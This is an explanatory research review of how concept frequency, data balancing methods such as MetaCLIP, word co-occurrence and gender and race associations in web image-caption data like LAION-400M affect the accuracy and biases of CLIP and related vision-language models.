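The simplest method is to search the captions. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) does this for 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests. Their program reduces words to dictionary form, so that "dogs" counts as "dog", and indexes which captions contain each word. For a concept such as "tropical kingbird", it looks up each word and keeps the captions that contain both.

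A caption may contain the word for a concept that the picture doesn't show. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, had to exclude captions with the word "truck" from their count of rams, because Ram is also a brand of truck. Captions also repeat words printed in the image, such as a slogan on a mug. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) found printed text in 54.6% of the images in LAION's set of two billion English image-caption pairs.

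The other method is to search the images. Udandarao and colleagues used RAM++, a model that takes a picture and a list of concepts and returns the ones it detects. This finds the dog in a photograph captioned "Summer 2014", but RAM++ makes mistakes too, probably more often on rare things. For their main results, they counted only the pairs in which both the caption search and RAM++ found the concept.

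The two searches often give different results. Udandarao and colleagues called an image-caption pair misaligned if the searches found no concept in both the caption and the image. By this measure, 5.3% of LAION-400M is misaligned, about 17% of Conceptual 3M and Conceptual 12M, and 36.5% of YFCC-15M, whose pictures come from Flickr. People who upload holiday photographs often write about the trip rather than what is in the picture. LAION-400M's figure is probably low because CLIP was used to discard poor matches. The measure is lenient, since a picture of a dog on a beach captioned "beach" counts as aligned.

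### The log-linear trend

Udandarao and colleagues compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators trained on five data sets. For the CLIP models, they grouped concepts of similar frequency and averaged the zero-shot accuracy in each group. The averages lay close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of frequency. The same pattern appeared for image search and for the generators, and when they counted concepts in captions alone or images alone.

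A straight line on such a plot means that

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n$$

where *n* is the number of pairs containing the concept, and *a* and *b* depend on the model and the test. Suppose accuracy is 30% for concepts with 1,000 pairs and *b* is 10 points. Concepts with 10,000 pairs would then average 40%, those with 100,000 would average 50%, and those with a million 60%. The first ten-point gain corresponds to 9,000 extra pairs and the last to 900,000. Doubling the number of pairs is worth only three points, whether it means 1,000 more or 500,000 more. (The formula must fail at the extremes, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and zero has no logarithm.)

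This matters because most concepts are rare. In all the data sets, more than two-thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequencies compared with the size of the set. The same concepts also tend to be rare in each set. Correlations between the sets' concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, even though their makers had collected and cleaned them in quite different ways. Switching from one general web collection to another will therefore do little to help a model recognise rare concepts such as wormsnakes.

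Udandarao and colleagues also tested whether frequent concepts do well because the training set contains near-copies of the test images. They took 200 million LAION pairs, removed the 50 million most similar to the test data, and analysed a model trained on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear trend remained. They also found the trend in models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million computer-generated images and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts. This second control is more informative because it weakens the link between a concept and its usual frequency on the web. Some of the link remains, because image generators also learn from web data and may draw rare things badly.

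They then built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, with about 130,000 hand-checked images. All 40 CLIP models they tried scored lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. The gap was narrower for the larger models, among which each extra point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

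### Whether frequency is the cause

The trend comes from comparing different concepts, and frequent concepts differ from rare ones in more than frequency. Wen and colleagues list "T-shirt" and "mobile phone" among the ImageNet classes most common on the web, and "barn spider" and "gyromitra" (a kind of mushroom) among the rarest. A barn spider looks like many other spiders, so it might be harder to recognise than a T-shirt even if both were equally common on the web. Some errors have nothing to do with the amount of data, such as those that arise because ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

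When Wen and colleagues looked at individual ImageNet classes instead of group averages, they found only a weak correlation between frequency and accuracy across 41 open CLIP models. In YFCC-15M, they found fewer than ten captions for each of 29 classes, yet a CLIP model trained on that set reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of them. They found no captions for the kuvasz, a white Hungarian dog, but the model still recognised 48% of its pictures. Their search may have missed a few captions, but hardly enough to explain these accuracies.

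The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Averaging over a group of concepts removes the scatter within it, so the averages can lie close to a line even when results for individual concepts vary widely. When Wen and colleagues averaged their own results this way, models also did worse on rare classes, though with a wide spread. They found stronger correlations on tests of bird species, flowers and satellite images, three subjects that Udandarao and colleagues also included. Frequency therefore predicts a model's average performance on a thousand rare concepts well, but its performance on any one of them poorly.

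Wen and colleagues also counted how often each model chose each class, rightly or wrongly, and found almost no relation to the class's frequency in training. As the PMI analysis predicts, CLIP does not label an unclear picture "T-shirt" just because it has seen many T-shirts. The claim that data make some concepts more "probable" is therefore mostly wrong if it means that CLIP picks common labels by default. Common concepts have an advantage because the model recognises them somewhat more accurately.

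To find out why CLIP copes so well with uneven data, Wen and colleagues trained small models on about 450,000 captioned images at a time and changed one factor after another:

- **Captions.** Combining the title, description and tags of each Flickr image, instead of using only some of them, raised accuracy and weakened the link with frequency.
- **Classes per step.** A batch of 1,024 pairs contains only about 600 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a rare class does not have to compete with every common class at every step. When they gave an ordinary classifier a random subset of classes at each step, its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a simple CLIP model.
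- **Variety.** Web images that differed more within each class produced models that depended less on frequency.
- **Imbalance.** Web images with the more even class frequencies of the Flickr set produced a less biased model than web images with their natural frequencies.

The last result shows that frequency has an effect of its own, at least in small models. The others show that better captions or more varied pictures can partly compensate for a concept's rarity, so the effect of frequency is less precise than a raw count of pairs suggests.

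### Balancing over a list of terms

Larger experiments change the mix of concepts on purpose. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes MetaCLIP, Meta's reconstruction of OpenAI's data. The team rebuilt OpenAI's list of 500,000 terms from WordNet and the English Wikipedia, then searched for them in English captions from Common Crawl. About half of the captions contained at least one term, which left 1.6 billion image-caption pairs. About 114,000 terms had no matches, while about 16,000 had more than 20,000 each and together accounted for about 95% of all matches. The term "photo" had 54 million.

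The balancing step then applies OpenAI's quota of 20,000 pairs per term. A term with fewer matches keeps all of them. A term with more matches selects each of its captions with a probability of 20,000 divided by its number of matches, which for "photo" is about 1 in 2,700. A caption stays if any of its terms selects it. "Photo of a saluki" therefore stays for certain if fewer than 20,000 captions mention salukis, whereas "untitled photo" will almost always go. (The paper states that only 20,000 captions with "photo" remain, but under this rule the number must be higher.)

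In an ideal model, balancing would not affect zero-shot classification. It selects examples by caption alone, so the kinds of image that go with each caption stay the same. For any given image, the PMI of every caption shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Any effect of balancing must come from the limits of real models and data, such as having too few examples of a saluki to learn what one looks like.

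The effect was large. Xu and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 400 million balanced pairs and another on all 1.6 billion matched pairs, showing each the same total number of examples.

| Test | All 1.6 billion pairs | 400 million balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.9% | 65.5% |
| Bird species | 50.8% | 63.4% |
| Aircraft models | 19.9% | 26.8% |
| Pet breeds | 83.1% | 88.7% |
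| Car models | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 58.2% | 41.5% |
| Average of 26 tests | 56.6% | 58.2% |

Balancing made results much worse for some subjects, which suggests that it removed more than junk. "1", "2" and "3" were among the 20 most frequent terms, with 30 to 47 million matches each, so the quota removed a large share of the captions containing digits. Results for car models may have got worse for a similar reason, since the web is full of car advertisements.

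But balancing also removes some junk and favours captions with several listed terms, so we cannot credit the whole gain to frequency. A second comparison by Xu and colleagues helps separate these effects. From a larger pool, they made one set with a quota of 20,000 pairs per term and another with a quota of 170,000, which adds pairs only for the more common terms. The model trained with the smaller quota was better at birds (71.4% against 67.8%), while the one trained with the larger quota was better at cars (77.2% against 73.0%). Their averages were almost equal.

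Balancing also works at a much smaller scale. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Pre-training with Image-text Pair Pruning Based on Word Frequency* (2024) compares models trained on half of Conceptual 3M. They reached 11.5% on ImageNet without balancing, 12.9% with MetaCLIP's method and 13.4% with a method that removes pairs based on how common their words are.

### Whose list?

Setting a quota per term requires someone to choose the terms. In *Culture machine*, the humanities scholars Munn and Badri (2025) read MetaCLIP's list as a statement of what counts as culture. Using simple counts and their own reading, they found more than 110 languages in the first 100,000 entries, but nearly two-thirds of those entries were in English. The list has 1,585 entries marked as films and 1,320 marked as television series, with a Western slant. Sport and violence dominate the roughly 4,000 event entries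 that begin with a year. More than 300 entries contain the word "history", including histories of pizza, Facebook and the Ford Motor Company, but only one of them also contains the word "war".

Munn and Badri argue that the list turns something open-ended into a closed set, and that deciding what is salient (they mean what deserves to be included) is "deeply political". They contrast the list with the embedding space, where concepts have no hard borders and are defined by being nearer to some things than to others. In their view, MetaCLIP combines the two by building a flexible space on a fixed inventory. They think such an inventory leaves out things like oral tradition, feelings and relationships between people.

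Their study is limited because it examines the list and not the trained model. The model isn't trained on the list itself, and an entry has no effect if no caption matches it. But the selection rule supports their concern more strongly than their own counts do, because leaving a term off the list can nearly remove a concept from the training data even when the web contains it. Suppose a caption reads "photo of a" followed by the name of a local festival. If the name is on the list and rare, the pair is certain to be kept. If the name is not on the list, selection depends on "photo", "of" and "a", and the pair has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being kept.

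From an engineering standpoint, leaving out the list would not make the data neutral, because popularity on the web would then set the mix and 16,000 terms would crowd out the rest. At 400 million pairs, Xu and colleagues got 57.4% on ImageNet from raw English data, 60.8% from captions that matched the list and 65.5% after balancing. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) gives balancing a theoretical basis by treating it as one step of a general procedure for adjusting data to chosen overall proportions. These are good reasons to use a list, but not to prefer this one. Xu and colleagues compared several quotas, but took the list's design from OpenAI. A list drawn from the Hindi or Arabic Wikipedia would also spread the data more evenly, but over different concepts.

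### Balancing every batch

MetaCLIP discards pairs once, before training. In *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* (CVPR 2026), Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues instead select pairs anew at every training step. They first labelled 128 million pairs from DataComp's largest pool with the concepts visible in each image. Because RAM++'s confidence scores were unreliable on such a long list of concepts, they added a second model to locate each object in the image. The resulting dataset, DataConcept, covers 12,253 concepts.

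At each step, the method draws 20,480 random pairs and trains on only 4,096 of them. The version for classification adds pairs one at a time, always taking the one with the highest score:

$$h(i) = \frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{c\in C_i}\left(\frac{t_c-n_c}{t_c}+\frac{1}{F_c}\right)$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of concepts in image *i*, $t_c$ is the target number for concept *c*, $n_c$ is how many the batch already has, and $F_c$ is how many the 20,480 pairs contain. A concept that has reached its target adds nothing. The first fraction favours concepts the batch still lacks, and the second gives a bonus to rare ones. In an example from the paper, a batch chosen this way had 3,234 different concepts, compared with 1,945 in a random batch.

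| Training method | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" | Average for classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, random batches | 17.3% | 5.1% | 28.2% |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP-style balancing | 18.2% | 5.3% | 26.9% |
| CLIP, concept-balanced batches | 21.9% | 7.5% | 30.7% |
| SigLIP, random batches | 17.2% | 5.2% | 26.4% |
| SigLIP, MetaCLIP-style balancing | 20.3% | 5.3% | 28.0% |
| SigLIP, concept-balanced batches | 24.1% | 7.0% | 30.9% |

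All the models trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats. The balanced batches contained fewer distinct pairs and repeated some up to five times, but still gave better results. The MetaCLIP-style version is Ghosh and colleagues' adaptation, which balances image tags instead of caption terms, so it is not a direct test of Meta's data. Its results do suggest that balancing can do more harm than good when it permanently removes most of a small data set.

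A different rule, which selected the images with the most concepts in them, raised accuracy at matching pictures and descriptions on the Flickr test from 16.2% to 21.9%. Photographs in such tests usually show several things, whereas ImageNet pictures tend to show one. The best mix therefore depends on the task, as well as on whose culture it should represent.

These models are small, and even the improved ones recognise few of the rare concepts. Ghosh and colleagues found that most of the advantage remained after ten times as much training, but they have not tried the method at the scale of the leading models.

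Collecting new pairs for chosen concepts can have a larger effect. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) describes EntityNet, a set of about 33 million pairs gathered for particular entities. A model trained on it identified 38.3% of the images in a test of 1,010 species, compared with 16.7% for a model of the same type trained on DataComp-1B, which has over 40 times as many pairs. On ImageNet, the EntityNet model scored 61.5% and the DataComp-1B model scored 69.2%. The two sets differ in more than concept frequency, but the result shows that a model trained on a much larger set can still do worse on concepts that rarely appear in it.

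### Repairing rare classes after training

A model may fail on a concept because its image encoder cannot tell the thing apart from others, or because the name's embedding is in the wrong place. *LiteEmbed* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) provides a way to distinguish these causes. The method leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and uses just a few pictures of each class to learn only a vector for a placeholder word, which replaces the class name in prompts such as "a photo of \*".

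One of their examples is anarsa, a fried Indian sweet. The name's average cosine similarity with pictures of anarsa was only 0.19, and CLIP recognised none of them. Yet the name's nearest neighbours among texts were other Indian sweets. The text encoder had placed "anarsa" roughly correctly relative to other words, but not relative to pictures.

The obvious repair, moving the text embedding towards the example pictures, can make the model confuse similar concepts. It raised accuracy on anarsa to 100%, but when the researchers did the same for malapua, a similar-looking sweet, accuracy on anarsa fell to 30%. Both embeddings had moved to the same place, which represented something like "round, golden-brown food". LiteEmbed also aims to keep the new embedding close to broader concepts such as "dessert" and away from lookalikes.

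On 80 Indian foods, CLIP's accuracy was 39.1%. A simple repair, moving the embeddings towards the pictures, raised it to 45.3%, and the full method raised it to 69.1%. The average cosine similarity between pictures and their correct names rose from 0.28 to 0.65 with the simple repair, but only to 0.39 with the full method. The full method was more accurate despite this lower similarity because accuracy depended on the correct name being closer to a picture than competing names were.

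Average accuracy across eight collections of foods, celebrities, landmarks and other subjects rose from 23.2% to 58.7% with four pictures per class. The image encoder did not change, so it must already have separated many of these classes. For those classes, the model lacked the link between name and picture, so they were weakly placed rather than absent.

However, a successful repair does not prove that the concept was in the training data. Agarwal and colleagues do not count how often their classes appear, and could not do so for OpenAI's training set, which is unpublished. One of the eight collections, TV100, consists of television series chosen because CLIP had not seen them. Accuracy on 60 of the series rose from 2.6%, barely above guessing, to 35.7%. The image encoder could evidently tell some of the series apart using features learned from other pictures. The remaining errors could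 mean that the encoder lacks the right features for the other series, or that four pictures were too few to find a good position for a series' name.

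## Which objects and people appear together

How often a concept appears in a data set does not show what appears with it. LAION-400M contains many pictures of loudspeakers and many of butter, but probably very few of butter melting on a loudspeaker. If co-occurrence shapes the embedding space, a model should recognise a loudspeaker less reliably when butter is melting on it. It should also place "nurse" closer to pictures of women than of men if most people pictured with that word are women. Researchers have tested both predictions on models trained on LAION-400M.

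### Counting pairs of words

In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) removed words such as "the" from the captions, reduced the rest to dictionary form and kept the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times. They then computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of pairs of these words across all the captions. Raw counts would not have separated the effect of a rare pair from the effect of rare words, because rare pairs tend to consist of rare words and models already do worse on rare concepts.

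This PMI of two words is a proxy, since CLIP's ideal scores depend on the PMI of an image and a caption, and an object's visual surroundings depend on what people photograph together. Qu and Xie assume that words that appear in the same captions name things that appear in the same pictures, and they acknowledge that they have not checked this against images labelled by people.

The 21,718 words form about 236 million pairs, many of which never occur in the data. Qu and Xie added one to every pair's count so that no pair gets a PMI of minus infinity. Levy and Goldberg mention a similar remedy.

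The published PMI values are as low as −17.9 for "breakfast" and "banana" and −23.0 for "rifle" and "muffin" because the formula divides the counts by the number of words (or word pairs) instead of the number of captions. This lowers every value by the same amount, about 19 if the logarithms are natural. Adding that amount back shows that breakfast and banana share captions roughly three times as often as expected by chance, and rifle and muffin about a fiftieth as often. The shift does not affect the correlations.

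### Loudspeakers and butter

For their main test, GenPairs, Qu and Xie paired ImageNet objects with "accessories", which are nouns or adjectives that a picture can show and that aren't ImageNet categories. They chose 200,000 pairs across the full PMI range. A language model wrote a one-sentence caption for each pair, and the image generator Flux drew the scene. They then tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the object from among the ImageNet classes.

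CLIP correctly labelled a picture of a loudspeaker with a thick cable around its base, but chose "joystick" for one with butter dripping onto it. It chose "Dutch oven" for a rifle with a muffin balanced on its stock, perhaps because the muffin moved the image's embedding towards kitchens.

Over the whole set, accuracy rose with the PMI of the pair (r = 0.97). Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for images in the top 5% of PMI values than for those in the bottom 5%, a relative difference of about 30%. When Qu and Xie averaged the PMI of all the word pairs in each caption, the correlation was 0.99 and the gap was 18 points.

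Rare objects are unlikely to explain the gap. A very common word cannot have a high PMI with anything because it already appears in so many captions, so the top group should, if anything, contain more rare words, and CLIP tends to recognise rare things less well. Larger encoders narrowed the gap only slightly, from 14.8 points for the smallest of four models trained on LAION-400M to 13.4 for the largest.

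The correlation of 0.97 between PMI and CLIP's accuracy must describe averages over groups of images with similar PMI, although the paper does not explain the grouping. CLIP gets each image either right or wrong, and a 14-point rise in accuracy leaves most of that variation unexplained. If PMI values follow a bell curve and accuracy rises steadily with them, the correlation between PMI and success on single images would be only about 0.07. As with concept frequency, averaging removes the scatter within each group. PMI is therefore useful for predicting CLIP's average accuracy over thousands of unusual combinations, but almost useless for predicting its result on any one of them.

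*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) calculated correlations for single examples in SCAN, a text-only test of whether a model can follow new combinations of familiar commands. Co-occurrence in training was only weakly associated with correct answers. The task is very different from labelling images, but a weak correlation for single examples is compatible with a strong one for group averages.

A more serious objection is that Flux may draw these pairs badly, because its own training data probably lack them too. If the rifle looks wrong in an image of a muffin on a rifle, CLIP may fail for that reason rather than because the pair is rare. Qu and Xie judged the low-PMI images realistic, but they list the dependence on image generators among their study's limitations.

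### Photographs with something added

Qu and Xie next used real photographs. For each ImageNet class, they generated pictures of accessories with a range of PMI values, cut them out, shrank them to at most a tenth of the photograph's size and pasted them onto it at random positions. Because the main object now came from a real photograph, Flux could no longer draw it incorrectly. Accuracy still rose with PMI (r = 0.75), and the gap between the top and bottom 5% was 10 points.

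The test shows that adding a small object affects what CLIP recognises, and that the effect depends on the object. The cause is harder to establish because pasting changes the image but not the training set. Accessories with a high PMI differ from the others in more than their co-occurrence counts. For instance, a leash gives a viewer more reason to expect a dog than a stapler does. Part of the gap could therefore come from usual accessories helping CLIP, rather than from unusual ones misleading it.

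Evidence from unedited photographs supports the same conclusion. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) counted which objects appear together in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked every object from 80 categories. They used a normalised PMI, which divides PMI by −log p(a,b), where p(a,b) is the share of images with both objects. This keeps every value between −1 and 1, which makes common and rare objects easier to compare. A toaster and a microwave are a typical pair, and a toaster and a car are an atypical one.

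For each object, one study collected photographs that showed it with typical partners and no atypical ones, and others that showed the reverse. OpenCLIP scored 11.0 points lower on the atypical photographs. Other kinds of model, including object detectors and a model similar to LLaVA, had gaps of about 5 points or more. The gap was smaller in larger models but did not shrink with more training data. The co-occurrence counts come from COCO rather than OpenCLIP's own training data, so this result supports the general pattern but does not link the errors to particular captions.

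Collecting more data is an impractical fix because specific combinations are so rare. *SuperCLIP* (2025) searched 10 million captions from DataComp-1B and found 216 that mention both a cat and a car. Only six of these also describe something as orange or grey.

A better test of the cause is to change what appears together during training. Qu and Xie did this by fine-tuning CLIP (training the finished model further) on ImageNet photographs with accessories pasted in. On new photographs edited the same way, the gap fell from 10 points to 1. On GenPairs, though, the link between PMI and accuracy was almost the same as after fine-tuning on unedited photographs. Qu and Xie suggest that the two tests measure different things. The model may have learned to ignore small cut-outs, which would be easier than learning to separate the objects in a coherent scene.

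Gairola and colleagues got a similarly uneven result with other kinds of model. They pasted objects into training images, favouring those that rarely appear with the main object. This narrowed the gap by up to 23.0 points on their own computer-generated test scenes, but by at most 1.6 points on COCO photographs. These experiments used detectors and a classifier built on a self-supervised model, which learns from images without captions. They show that co-occurrence in training can cause this kind of error, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment by training CLIP from scratch.

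A model may not need captions to learn which objects appear together. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) found co-occurrence information in self-supervised models, especially in the last layers used during training. CLIP's image encoder also learns from whole scenes, so it could associate toasters with microwaves even if every caption mentioned only one of them. The PMI of caption words may therefore predict CLIP's errors partly because it reflects which objects people photograph together.

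### Questions about pictures

Qu and Xie also tested LLaVA, which answers questions about images. It passes the output of a CLIP image encoder through a small connecting network to a language model. They trained one version with a CLIP encoder pretrained on LAION-400M and compared it with the public version, which uses OpenAI's encoder. For each question, they averaged the PMI of all word pairs in the question and its correct answer.

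| Questions | CLIP encoder trained by | Correlation with PMI | Gap between top and bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions about photographs | OpenCLIP, on LAION-400M | 0.62 | 15 points |
| Yes-or-no questions about photographs | OpenCLIP, on LAION-400M | 0.80 | 4 points |
| Questions about text in images | OpenCLIP, on LAION-400M | 0.70 | 15 points |
| Open questions about photographs | OpenAI | 0.73 | 13 points |
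| Questions about text in images | OpenAI | 0.76 | 10 points |

A high correlation does not imply a large effect. Yes-or-no questions have a higher correlation than open questions, but their gap is only about a quarter as large.

The PMI values come from LAION-400M, but they predict the accuracy of the LLaVA version with OpenAI's encoder about equally well. Qu and Xie infer that web collections share the same common and rare pairs. This is plausible because concept frequencies agree closely between data sets. But both versions of LLaVA also use the same kind of language model and were tested on the same questions. The language model has learned from text that "wear" and "glasses" go together, and questions about unusual combinations may be harder whichever encoder is used. The experiment cannot separate these influences from CLIP's. Replacing the smallest of four CLIP encoders with the largest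 reduced the gap for open questions only from 15.8 to 14.0 points.

Qu and Xie also report a bias towards "yes". LLaVA gives this answer more often when the words in a question are more strongly associated (r = 0.77). It would thus be more likely to answer "yes" to a question about a dog and a frisbee than to one about a dog and a spoon. Qu and Xie conclude that this happens regardless of what the image shows. However, their figure covers only questions whose correct answer is "yes", where a bias towards "yes" and better recognition look the same. Telling them apart would require checking whether stronger association also makes LLaVA answer "yes" more often when the correct answer is "no".

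### Who appears in LAION-400M

Similar associations affect how models classify people. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) tested CLIP on COCO photographs with equal numbers of women and men. The difference in accuracy between women and men correlated with how strongly each gender is associated with the surroundings, as measured by PMI. But tracing such differences to the training data requires knowing who is in the training pictures, which captions often omit.

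In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the data set's images. They used a copy downloaded in 2022, with about 376 million image-text pairs. An object detector drew boxes around people. After the team discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, about 200 million remained, in 107.5 million images.

Three larger vision-language models first labelled perceived gender in 3 million boxes. A faster classifier, trained on 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed (with a looser rule for boxes that show both women and men), then labelled the rest. It matched 97.2% of the labels held back for testing. A second classifier labelled perceived race or ethnicity. It agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, which was only moderately well. The labels record how people look to a model, and the gender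 labels have no non-binary category.

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. The rest are unclear or show both. The classifier labelled the people in around 28% of the boxes as White, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. More than half of the boxes have no clear race label. The much smaller Conceptual 12M has a similar make-up.

Girrbach and colleagues then searched the captions for 63 words connected with crime, such as "burglar", "fraud" and "terrorist". For each group, they compared its share of the people shown with these words to its usual share. Men's share was 57% higher than usual. The changes by perceived race or ethnicity were:

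| Group | Change in share with crime words |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

An increase of 206% means that people perceived as Middle Eastern were about three times as common in these images as in the data set generally. The captions do not necessarily call anyone a criminal. A picture captioned "terrorist" may show a victim or a politician, and the list includes "battery", which also matches advertisements for phone batteries. But CLIP learns from these pairings whatever the captions mean. Excluding neutral captions, 33% of those with pictures of men were negative in tone, compared with 21% of those with pictures of women.

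These counts may explain one of the earliest findings about bias in CLIP. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) tested OpenAI's model on 10,000 photographs of faces, using a list of labels that included three related to crime. The model assigned 16.5% of the male faces and 9.8% of the female faces to those three. These rates depended on the list of labels, and adding "child" considerably lowered them for young people. OpenAI has not published its training data, so LAION's counts can explain this result only by analogy.

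Girrbach and colleagues directly compared LAION-400M with a CLIP model trained on it. They tested 59 crime words, and all but "felony" were associated more with men than with women in both the data and the model. The data predicted the strength of this association less well than its direction. In the model, the crime words most strongly associated with men in the data had only a slightly stronger association with men than the other crime words did.

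### From counts to association scores

To compare data and model across many words, Girrbach and colleagues needed a number for each. For the data, they took all captions that contain a word, kept those whose images show only women or only men, and calculated the share that show women. For CLIP, they used an association score, a standard tool in research on bias in embeddings:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_F - \bar{s}_M}{\sigma}$$

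Here $\bar{s}_F$ is the word's average cosine similarity with a set of images of women, $\bar{s}_M$ is its average with a set of images of men, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the cosines across both sets. If "nurse" averages 0.24 with the images of women and 0.22 with the images of men, and $\sigma$ is 0.02, then d is 1, so "nurse" is one standard deviation closer to the images of women. A negative score means a word is closer to the images of men. Because both averages compare the same text with images, the modality gap does not distort the difference.

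The main analysis covers 2,261 words for occupations and social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", each of which appears in at least 100 captions. R² measures how well a straight line predicts a word's association score from its share of women. An R² of 0 means the line does no better than guessing the average score for every word, and 1 means it predicts every score perfectly.

R² was 0.71 with images of people from LAION-400M, and 0.64 and 0.57 with two other image collections. Results for 12 CLIP models followed the same pattern. For Stable Diffusion, Girrbach and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each word and counted how many showed women. Here R² was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4, both trained on parts of LAION-5B.

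Girrbach and colleagues describe 60–70% of the gender bias as predictable from the data, where the percentage refers to squared differences between words. With an R² of 0.64, the line's typical error is still 60% as large as it would be without knowledge of the data (√0.36 = 0.6). The fit is still closer than Qu and Xie's r = 0.97 implies for single images, because each point here is a single word, not an average over many words.

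R² also doesn't measure whether a model exaggerates the bias in its data. If every association score doubled, the fitted line would be steeper but R² would be the same. There are signs that models distort this bias. CLIP tends to associate words that appear about equally often with women and men more strongly with men, and Stable Diffusion still produces mainly pictures of men for many words that appear mostly with women.

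The PMI analysis suggests that the relationship between a word's gender balance and CLIP's bias is not quite linear. In an ideal model, the difference between a word's scores for women and for men follows the log odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), where *s* is the share of women. Raising the share from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log odds, but raising it from 89% to 99% adds 2.50. The curve should therefore be steepest at the ends, and Girrbach and colleagues found that CLIP's bias grows faster than linearly for the most male-dominated words. But fitting a curve instead of a line raised R² by only one to three points. The male lean of evenly balanced words is harder to explain with PMI. Women are the rarer group in the data, so an even split should, if anything, produce a slight lean towards women.

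The choice of test images affects the result because photographs of women and men differ in more than gender. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) compared computer-generated faces that vary one feature at a time with descriptions such as "a friendly person". Smiling changed CLIP's scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did. If the women in a set of test photographs smile more than the men, an association score will partly measure smiling.

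Girrbach and colleagues suggest several reasons for the variation around the line. A word may become associated with a gender indirectly, by often appearing with another word associated with that gender. The training method may strengthen some associations and weaken others. Some of the remaining variation is probably measurement error, since the gender labels contain mistakes and many words have more than one meaning. The fit was poorer for a different list with more adjectives and other general words, which often appear in captions unrelated to people.

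Too few captions paired the chosen words with people who were not White to support a conclusion about race. A shortage of examples makes bias harder to measure, but it is not evidence that the bias is smaller.

The overall relationship is strong evidence that a model's gender associations follow those of web images. It is weaker evidence that LAION-400M in particular caused them. Other web collections probably contain similar associations, so a model trained on one collection might match the counts from another almost as well.

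### The group that goes unnamed

Associations also affect which features of a person CLIP treats as needing a label. Linguists call a form marked if it carries an extra label and unmarked if it is the default. For example, "lion" is unmarked and can refer to the whole species, whereas "lioness" is marked. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) asked in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* whether CLIP similarly treats some people as the default and others as marked.

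A study tested one of OpenAI's CLIP models on FairFace, a collection of face photographs with similar numbers of people from seven racial or ethnic groups. For each face, CLIP scored the caption "a photo of a person" against seven captions that added a race or ethnicity. The plain caption scored highest for 47.9% of White faces. It scored highest for about 5% of faces or fewer in five of the other six groups, and for less than 17% in the sixth. In a similar test with gender, the plain caption scored highest for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women.

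Wolfe and Caliskan also measured self-similarity, the average cosine between the images in a group. It was lowest for White people (0.573) and highest for Indian people (0.626). They interpret this as a sign that race is less salient in CLIP's embeddings of White people. But a group can also score high if its members look alike. Children under three had the highest score of any age group, 0.692.

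Wolfe and Caliskan attributed these patterns to the language and society behind the training data, but had no data to check. Counts from LAION-400M now suggest a mechanism. Suppose 60% of the people in a data set are White and 15% are Black, close to what Girrbach and colleagues found among people with a clear race label. Suppose also that captions use "White person" and "Black person" only for the right group. "White person" can then appear with White people at most 1.7 times as often as expected by chance, while "Black person" can appear with Black people up to 6.7 times as often. If captions use plain "person" equally for everyone, it appears with each group exactly as often as expected by chance. For White people, "White person" is therefore only slightly more strongly associated than "person", and errors in a real model could easily reverse that difference.

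The same argument works less well for gender. Girrbach and colleagues say that CLIP treats men as the default because there are more of them, but the shares of men (42%) and women (35%) are not far apart, and the calculation gives ratios of about 1.8 for men and 2.2 for women. Caption writers' habits may contribute more. If they tend to write "woman" for women but "person" or "player" for men, the word "person" will have a higher PMI with men than with women.

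Results from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* fit the idea that the label "White" is only weakly tied to pictures of White people. In zero-shot classification, CLIP gave the correct race for 58.3% of White faces and 91.3% of other faces. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings reached about 93% for both groups, so the image encoder had captured the difference even though the text label did not match it well.

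Hausladen and colleagues repeated the markedness test on three collections of faces, one of them computer-generated, and got similar results for the generated faces and the real photographs. In the generated set, "a photo of a person" had its highest cosines with Asian women and its lowest with Black men. White men were not the closest to "person", which again suggests that the weak "White" label matters more than any special closeness between "person" and White faces. But Girrbach and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with blended faces in which the faces closest to "person" also tended to be closest to "White", with a correlation of up to 0.82.

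A similar default is easier to see in image generators, because any person they depict must have some appearance. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes a study in which Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men.

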